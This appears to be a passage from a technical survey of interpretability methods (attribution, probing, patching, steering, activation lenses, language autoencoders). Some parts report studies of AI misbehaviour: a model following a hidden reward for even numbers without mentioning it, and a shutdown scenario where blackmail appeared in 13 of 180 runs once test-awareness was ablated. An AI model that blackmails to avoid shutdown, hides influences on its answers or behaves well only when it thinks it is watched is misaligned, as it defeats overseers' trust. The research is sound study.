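The LRP result depends on the rule for dividing the scores. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that one common rule, the epsilon rule, equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear step is the ReLU. The epsilon rule gives zeros for both A and B. The $z^+$ rule counts only positive contributions. In B it ignores the −1 from $g_3$ and splits the output between $g_1$ and $g_2$. In A the only positive contribution is the constant 1, so the inputs get scores of zero.

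| Measurement, with baseline (0, 0, 0) where needed | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and occlusion at (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients and Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule, at (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| LRP, epsilon rule, at (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| LRP, $z^+$ rule, at (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
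| Probe accuracy for $a$ | 75% | 100% |
| Probe accuracy for $c$ | 100% | 50% |

The $z^+$ rule gives the two networks different scores, but those scores don't describe either computation, and the same sensitivity can produce serious errors. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an image classifier in which some regions of the input have no connection to the output. Adding a layer where signals from those regions enter and then cancel doesn't change the classifier's outputs, but the $z^+$ rule then gives nearly all the credit to regions that cannot affect the result.

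Researchers who work with LRP respond that its scores depend on the network's structure by design, because the method follows messages through the network. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) gives the same explanation but also proposes reducing this dependence by rewriting each network in a standard form before computing scores. For example, a program can merge a convolution with the rescaling step next to it, since both are linear. Merging linear steps would not turn A into B, because neither network has two consecutive linear steps.

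### How far equal outputs fix the inside

Two networks with the same outputs must sometimes hold much the same information. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, considered two networks whose last hidden layers have the same width and feed a final linear layer. If the networks always give the same output scores, and there are enough independent scores to determine the hidden vector, then each network's last hidden layer is an invertible linear transformation of the other's, plus a constant shift. A linear probe on one therefore has an equally accurate counterpart on the other.

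This result does not apply to A and B because each has a single output, which cannot determine two or three hidden numbers. If network A also had to output $c$, its two outputs would determine both $h_1$ and $h_2$. Under the same conditions, a linear probe on any other network with two hidden units and those outputs would then recover $c$ perfectly and $a$ with 75 per cent accuracy. A language model is closer to this case because it computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a vector of a few thousand numbers. However, the theorem covers only the last hidden layer and requires the scores themselves to match, which someone who sees only the generated text cannot check.

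If a network has too few outputs to determine its hidden layer, that layer can vary freely. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows that even in a two-layer network without ReLUs, the weights can change continuously while the output stays the same. As the weights change, so do the hidden activations and what a linear probe can decode from them.

Separately trained networks also differ inside. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. They then patched activations from one run into another to find the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained in the same way from different random starts, needed two or three attention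 heads on a sentence-completion task. These models were 98.9 to 99.8 per cent accurate, so their behaviour was similar but not provably identical.

### Why the difference matters if the outputs are equal

Networks A and B agree only while $a$ and $b$ are not negative, so how they work can matter even to someone who only wants to know whether the alarm works. Suppose a broken detector sends −1 while the other reports smoke, so that $a = -1$ and $b = 1$. In network A, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$ and the output is 0, so the alarm stays silent during a fire. In network B, $g_1 = 0$, $g_2 = 1$ and $g_3 = 0$, so the output is 1 and the alarm sounds.

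This is predictable from the weights. A adds the two readings before applying the ReLU, so a negative reading can cancel a positive one. B applies a ReLU to each reading first, which turns −1 into 0.

Probe accuracies on the eight ordinary inputs distinguish A from B but don't predict which of them will fail. Suppose we modify B so that $g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + 1)$ and $g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b + 1)$, and subtract 2 from the output. On the eight inputs, the modified network gives the same outputs as B, and probes still recover $a$ perfectly and $c$ at chance. But at $a = -1$ and $b = 1$ it computes 0 + 2 − 0 − 2 = 0, and fails as A does.

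Post-hoc methods can find the fault if they test the right inputs. Occlusion at (1, 1, 1), replacing $a$ with −1, gives $a$ a score of 1 in A and 0 in B. This is consistent with the argument from implementation invariance, because the two networks compute different functions once negative inputs are allowed. But somebody has to think of testing −1, and choosing the right test is harder for a photograph or a long prompt, which can go wrong in far more ways than a smoke detector.

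Deleting $h_2$ from network A leaves its output unchanged on every possible input, so no test of outputs can distinguish the original network from the modified one. However, the accuracy of the probe for $c$ drops from 100 per cent to chance. The unused unit can still matter to someone who reuses the hidden layer. For example, if $c$ were an applicant's sex and a lender passed these activations to another program, that program could use the applicant's sex.

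Even knowing a network's weights may not be enough to determine how it computes its output, because several descriptions can fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exactly one of the two inputs is 1". They tested only two candidate algorithms, each a different sequence of logical steps, and the network matched both perfectly. For each algorithm, they could assign the steps to more than one set of units, and changing the activations of those units always had the effect expected from the algorithm. They suggest that researchers could either accept several valid explanations, if each helps people predict or control the network's behaviour, or adopt stricter criteria.

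## Use: whether the output depends on what was read

In network A, the small fire alarm, a probe can read the lights from $h_2$, but the weights show that the output does not depend on that unit. The weights of a large network are too complicated to show this, so researchers have to change an activation during a run and check whether the output changes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

The experimenter runs the network on an input and records the output. In a second run on the same input, a hook replaces the activation at a chosen layer, and the later layers compute as usual from the new value. The difference between the two outputs is the effect of the change.

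Ablation replaces the activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs. It can also remove a single direction from a vector, such as the direction a probe found. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the new vector is

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 4), for example, leaves (0, 4).

Patching takes the replacement value from another run. In network A, $h_1$ is 0 on the input (1, 1, 1) and 1 on (0, 0, 0). Copying that 1 into the run on (1, 1, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0. Copying the value of $h_2$ from (0, 0, 0), which is 0, leaves the output at 1. The output therefore depends on $h_1$ but not on $h_2$.

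Setting $h_1$ to zero would not have revealed this, because $h_1$ is already 0 on (1, 1, 1). Its average over the eight possible inputs is 0.25, and setting $h_1$ to that average gives an output of 0.75. The result of an intervention depends on the replacement value, much as an attribution score depends on its baseline.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

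The direction often comes from a probe, or from the difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompt, and the experimenter tries several values of $\alpha$. Adding −1 to $h_1$ on the input (0, 0, 0) turns the alarm on. Adding −3 instead sets $h_1$ to −2 and the output to 3. No input could produce either number, because a ReLU never returns a negative value.

In a language model, patching usually involves two prompts that differ in one respect. Joshi and colleagues give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". An experimenter could copy the activations at layer 5 from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run and check whether "Rome" replaces "Paris". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of patching a component $n$ as

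$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')) - \mathcal{L}(x).$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ is the other prompt, and $n(x')$ is the component's activation on $x'$. $\mathcal{L}$ is a number computed from the output, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome".

The copying can go in either direction. Noising puts a value from the other prompt into the run that shows the behaviour, and denoising does the reverse. The results can differ when several components contribute to the answer. If the answer needs two components, corrupting either one destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, and the answer remains when only one is corrupted.

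### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals into association, intervention and counterfactual, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their main example is a model that refuses some requests.

| Kind of claim | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
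| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get around the model's safeguards) |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got a harmful answer, what change would have made the model refuse? | In that run, the change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

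Probes provide evidence of association. Suppose a probe accurately predicts refusal from the activations at layer 12. An earlier layer may have detected some other property of the request that affects both those activations and the refusal, by separate routes. Changing the activations would then not change the refusal rate. Ablation, patching and steering can detect such cases, so they support claims about the effects of interventions.

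Attribution methods are harder to classify as association or intervention. Joshi and colleagues class saliency maps, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME as association. But they count changing the prompt and observing the output as an intervention. Occlusion does the same with part of an input, so it is better classed as an intervention on the input. Shapley values and LIME also use runs on altered inputs, but their scores combine many changes and need not equal the effect of any single one. A gradient predicts the effect of a small intervention without performing it.

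Joshi and colleagues also argue that ordinary patching is not enough to support a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of what stays fixed when one thing changes. This seems too strict for claims about activations. If the weights are fixed and nothing is random, a second run on the same input differs only in the patched activation and whatever depends on it. Patching network A therefore shows that on (1, 1, 1) the output would have been 0 if $h_1$ had been 1. The objection is stronger for claims about concepts. For example, we cannot clearly say whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful until we specify which activations would have been different.

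Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported, for example when a paper described a probing result with a word like "encodes". The researchers attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

### Amnesic probing

An early way to test whether a model uses decodable information was to remove it and see how the output changed. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked how well BERT could still predict words.

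One control removed the same number of random directions, because any damage to the activations might make the predictions worse. A second control tested whether the original removal had taken out more than the property. It supplied the correct labels for the property and retrained the final step, which should restore the predictions if only that property was missing.

The table shows four of the six properties removed from the last layer. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94 per cent before any removal.

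| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

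A probe could find the starts of phrases fairly well, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Part of speech was about as easy to decode, and removing it lowered performance by 32 points. Across all six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much performance fell, although six is a small sample.

The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors destroys nearly everything in them. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing random directions did exactly as much harm as removing the probe's directions. By their own rule, this is no evidence that BERT used grammatical relations.

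Despite the result for phrases, BERT may have used phrase boundaries before the last layer. When the words were hidden, removing the starts of phrases did the most harm at layers 5 and 7, though the effect was small. Information can therefore remain decodable after the network has stopped using it.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that the original removal method was imprecise. In two of its three cases, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property. This did not happen with two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes the differences between the classes' average activations, and LEACE makes the smallest change that stops any linear probe from predicting the property. The original study's figures for particular properties are therefore less reliable than its general conclusion that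 decodable information may go unused.

Ravichander and colleagues found that their models retained tense without needing it. They found further evidence that models can retain properties they don't need in artificial tasks, where probes recovered a property at well above chance even though it appeared only as random noise.

### Detecting errors without correcting them

If a probe can tell when a model is about to give a false answer, steering the model along the probe's direction might correct the answer. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection Without Correction* on seven open models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The models answered 500 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, and any answer that didn't match the reference answer counted as a hallucination.

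Roy and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt (position 0) and at the next four positions as the model wrote its answer. They trained linear probes on these activations to separate correct answers from wrong ones, and tested the probes on held-out questions. For comparison, they calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer.

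To steer the model, they took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer and added it to the residual stream at position 0, in the layer where the probe worked best. They then let the model generate an answer. They tried three strengths in each direction.

| Model | Correct answers | Probe AUC | Confidence AUC | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 117M | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0% |
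| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0% |

Confidence was a better detector than the probe in the five largest models, even though the probe figures come from the best of the five positions. The largest gap in the paper's table is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, although the paper's text gives 0.157.

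The probe has the advantage of working before the model has written anything, whereas confidence requires an answer. Roy and colleagues suggest using probes for early warnings, but at position 0 the AUCs for the four largest models were only 0.603 to 0.663. The probes were significantly better at position 0 than at position 4 in two of the seven models, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.038. They say that the 0.012 result survives a correction for multiple comparisons, but with seven tests the p-value would have to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

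Roy and colleagues tried steering seven models at six strengths, and it did not correct a single wrong answer. Judging by their accuracy, the models gave about 2,400 wrong answers in total. Roy and colleagues suggest that the probe's direction may accompany errors without helping to cause them, or that a change at one layer and one position may be the wrong kind of intervention. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

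It also doesn't show that the models ignore the direction. Any change in the output would count as use, but Roy and colleagues counted only changes that made the answer correct. Steering might have produced a different wrong answer or made the model less confident. And if a model never learned who won a certain battle, steering it towards "correct" won't supply the name.

A rate of exactly zero is also surprising because it held even when the models chose tokens partly at random, which should make some wrong answers right by chance. The paper does not report how often steering changed an answer at all, which would have shown whether the intervention was working. Roy and colleagues also cite earlier work by Li and colleagues, who steered activations towards a "truth" direction to improve accuracy on another set of questions. The safest conclusion is that a probe's direction may not correct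 errors even when the probe detects them well.

### Objections to interventions

One objection is that an edited network may be in a state that no input could produce. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues exclude ablation with zeros or averages from their definition and use only values from real runs. But a value from a real run can still form an impossible combination with the other values. In network B, where $y = g_1 + g_2 - g_3$, the hidden units are (1, 1, 1) when both detectors report smoke and (0, 1, 0) when only the second does. Copying only $g_1$ from the second case into the first gives (0, 1, 1), and the output falls to 0. Someone who took $g_1$ to stand for the first detector would conclude that the alarm fails without that detector, although the second detector is enough to sound it.

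No input gives (0, 1, 1), because $g_3$ is on only when both detectors report smoke. Patching all three units at the same time gives (0, 1, 0), and the output correctly stays at 1. Experimenters can therefore reduce the problem by patching all the activations that depend on the same fact at the same time, if they know which ones they are.

Other components may also compensate for the one an experimenter removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Their method removes only what a linear probe can read, so the later layers could recover the information from what was left. If an ablation has no effect, the network can do without the component on those inputs, but it may still use that component when nothing is removed.

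Removing several components at once can expose such backups. There are too many combinations to test, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components that had seemed unimportant, to estimate how large an effect they might have missed. Another approach holds the later layers at their original values so that they can't compensate, which measures only a component's direct effect on the output.

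Even a successful edit may not reveal how the network normally works. Suppose that adding a vector makes a model refuse every request. The vector might only raise the score of "Sorry" as the first word, without involving whatever the model normally uses to recognise a harmful request. Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish between controlling a behaviour and claiming that the model represents the concept. They look for further evidence, such as whether the vector works on other kinds of prompt and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

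Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a stricter test for a complete explanation. The explanation must be a simple program whose steps correspond to parts of the network. At every step, probe-like functions translate the network's activations into the program's terms, and the result must nearly always match the program's own values. Replacing a part of the network with the corresponding step must also rarely change the output. Palumbo and colleagues test the steps one at a time and in sequence, because small errors can accumulate. If ten steps are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60 per cent of the time.

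They applied these tests to two small transformers, one of which had learned to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Nobody has an explanation this complete for a large language model. They describe the tests as a minimum, so an explanation that passes could still be wrong.

An explanation can also hold only for the prompts researchers tested. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked an attention head that an earlier study of a sentence-completion task had described as attending to the previous token. On a more varied set of 150 texts, the head gave the previous token its highest weight in only 42 per cent of cases.

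### Where attribution and patching meet

Some methods apply gradients to activations inside the network, and so combine attribution with recorded internal state. Grad-CAM draws heat maps for image classifiers in this way. It usually reads the last convolutional layer, where each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of activations. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of map $k$ at cell $(i, j)$, $Z$ is the number of cells and $y$ is the score of the chosen category, then

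$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the score with respect to map $k$. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its weight, adds the weighted maps, replaces negative totals with zero, and scales the result up to the image's size.

In some networks, Grad-CAM gives the exact effect of an ablation. ResNet-50 averages each map in its last convolutional layer over the grid and then computes a weighted sum, so the gradient is the same at every cell of a map. Grad-CAM's total at a cell, before the ReLU, therefore equals the drop in the score from setting all the activations at that cell to zero. At earlier layers, the total only estimates that drop. The heat map can also mislead about location, because each cell depends on a much larger part of the photograph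 than the patch it covers. Concept activation vectors also use gradients, to measure how the output changes as the activations move along a probe's direction.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without making it. Testing every component separately requires a forward pass for each, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient:

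$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}(x).$$

This is the gradient-times-difference formula from input attribution, with the activation in the other run as the baseline and the sign reversed. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component. For $h_1$ in network A, the change is 1 − 0 and the gradient is −1, so the estimate is −1. The estimate is exact because the output is linear in $h_1$.

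The estimate fails when the gradient changes between the two values. Suppose the experimenter patches the sum inside the ReLU instead of $h_1$. This sum is −1 on (1, 1, 1) and 1 on (0, 0, 0). The gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect of changing the sum from −1 to 1 is 0, but the patch lowers the output by 1. For the reverse patch, from 1 to −1, the estimate is (−2) × (−1) = 2, twice the true effect of 1.

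Language models have a similar problem with attention, because attention weights barely respond to small changes when one of them is close to 1. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. They also found errors when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 20 directly and lowers it by 19 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by about 5 per cent, the estimated total effect is close to zero and the component seems unimportant. To find such components, they repeat the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time.

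Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error from the curvature of the output, meaning how fast the gradient itself changes. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, then

$$I = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect from only the first term of the Taylor expansion. Suppose the output is the square of an activation, and a patch raises the activation from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the activation changes by 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4 and omits the second term, which is also 4. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score. Here the score is 1, which indicates that the error may be as large as the estimate.

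They found that most of the estimate's error came from the rest of the network, not from the patched component's own nonlinear rule. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's rule, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's curvature alone gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than making no correction.

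For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path between the two values into several steps and recompute both terms at each step. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Their theory assumes smooth functions, so it does not cover the ReLU in network A, whose second derivative is zero except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. Taking many steps would still help in network A, because the later steps start where the ReLU is on.

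Zhang and Wang recommend computing the fast estimate for every component and correcting it only where the reliability score is poor. The score already contains the second term, so this mainly saves the computation needed for the multi-step version. Kramár and colleagues instead rank the components by the estimate and patch the highest-ranked ones. Patching rules out components that the estimate wrongly ranked high, but it can miss those wrongly ranked low because the experimenter may never test them.

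## Putting internal state into words

Most people would rather have an explanation in sentences than in numbers. A language model can write a post-hoc explanation itself when asked for its reasons. Researchers have also developed methods that translate recorded activations into words.

### The reasons a model gives

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. When the model had a clear preference, they wrote the opposite choice into the start of its reply and let it continue, so the reasons it gave for that choice could not have been the real ones.

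The model argued for the choice the researchers had inserted in 88 per cent of cases. Its arguments can't explain how the choice came about, because the researchers had made it. When they inserted factual errors, or preferences that obviously didn't fit the person described, the model argued for the inserted text only 3 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that a model can write a reasonable defence of a choice regardless of how that choice was produced. Because the set-up is artificial, it doesn't show how often a model's reasons for its own choices are wrong.

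A model's text can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. In one condition, the instructions before the request included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number in that condition and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number when the line was absent.

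Comparing the two conditions, a form of occlusion, shows that the answer depended on the line. The effect was fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered it and it did not seem to appear through Anthropic's public interface. Because the model was answering a request and not explaining itself, its failure to mention the reward is an omission, not a false explanation. Still, someone who read only the replies would not have learned about the reward.

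### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest way to turn an activation into words borrows the model's own last step, which multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix $W_U$ to score every token. The logit lens applies the same step to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm is the model's rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which give a ranked list of tokens. This works fairly well in late layers, where the vector is already close to its final value, but badly in early layers, which may represent a concept along a different direction from the one $W_U$ uses.

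Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and $W_U$ uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "eight". A middle layer stores the idea of a spider in the second number, and later layers move it to the first. If the activation at the middle layer is (0, 2), the logit lens gives "eight", even though the activation represents a spider.

The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues corrects for what the later layers do. A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final layer at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of gradients that describes this effect, and the lens uses its average:

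$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

In the example, $J_\ell$ would swap the two numbers, turning (0, 2) into (2, 0), and the lens would output "spider". The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing.

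The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. Averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes up what a direction means with what the model is using it for in that prompt. In a question about a spider's legs, pushing the activation towards "spider" raises the score of "eight", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would link the direction to "eight". In other contexts the same push raises the scores of other words, so averaging leaves mainly the tendency to say "spider".

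Computing the matrices, which is done only once per model, takes one backward pass per prompt for every number in the residual stream, though software can batch the passes. Reading an activation afterwards takes a single matrix multiplication per layer. In tests on Sonnet 4.5, ten prompts were enough for the lens to outperform the methods it was compared with, and more prompts improved it modestly.

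The Jacobian lens belongs to both families of methods because it uses gradients to interpret a recorded activation. Attribution patching takes the gradient on a specific input, so it estimates an effect in that run. The lens instead interprets an activation the same way whatever the prompt, giving a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say across many contexts. A word near the top of the list may not have influenced the model's answer to the current prompt.

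A third method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It is the best of the three at predicting the next token and the Jacobian lens is the worst, but Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage of their lens. On a question whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens had learned to predict the answer early, so it showed "red" from about a third of the way through the model and hid the intermediate step.

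### Reading, swapping and removing concepts

The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers and the next token in the last few. The useful readings come from the layers in between, where the top words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 topped the list first, then 42, then 49. In the experiment with inserted choices, "BUT" appeared strongly just after the choice the model had not preferred, even though the model went on to argue for it.

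To test whether the model uses these representations, Gurnee and colleagues swapped them. Each token has its own direction at each layer, so they could swap an activation's components along two of these directions without changing the rest. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

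The experimenters then compared the lens with an ordinary probe direction. They computed this direction for each unspoken concept by taking the average activation over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They then split the direction into a part that a combination of 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part usually held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the larger remainder did so on 28 per cent. That fell to 6 per cent when they held the concept's lens directions at their original values, so most of the probe direction had little effect on the answer by itself.

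The largest intervention removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers. It left out directions for tokens the model was already likely to say next, so that the removal would affect intermediate concepts. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell close to zero under the heaviest version, and it scored well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on translation and summarising. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

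Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose as the basis of conscious access in the brain. The practical results don't depend on that comparison.

A narrower ablation removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark" during a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 stated that the scenario was a test in 71 per cent of runs before the ablation and 3 per cent after it. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before and 13 of 180 after. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, but most runs with the ablation still ended in a refusal, often on ethical grounds.

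The lens can show only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. Some lists make no sense to human readers.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break its lines at roughly the right width, which requires it to keep track of line length. No numbers appeared in the readings during this task, but they did appear when the model was asked how long a line was. Conversely, the lens can show information that the model isn't using for its current task. When the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings, but swapping it for "French" left the continuation in Spanish. The same swap did change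 the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder writes whole paragraphs about an activation, so single tokens don't limit it. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token's embedding, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and predicts the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise the reconstruction loss

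$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h),$$

where AV is the verbalizer, $z$ the description it writes and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions.

The fraction of variance explained compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

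$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carried much, but not all, of the information in the activations.

The loss does not measure whether a description is true or readable. Readability comes mainly from a warm start, in which the verbalizer learned to produce summaries from activations and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries by reading snippets of text and describing what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

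The two models could also have developed a private code inside normal-looking English. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Training and running the verbalizer take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

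### Testing the descriptions on two odd behaviours

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such transcript, descriptions of the model's internal state referred repeatedly to a Russian-speaking user, even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In five transcripts, in each of which the model answered in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

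The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The researchers tested another description by editing it. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and at the line break the verbalizer's text mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. They then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break.

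The edit worked about half the time, with the model ending its line with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour. But in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had located the planned rhyme, the replacement consistently produced "mouse".

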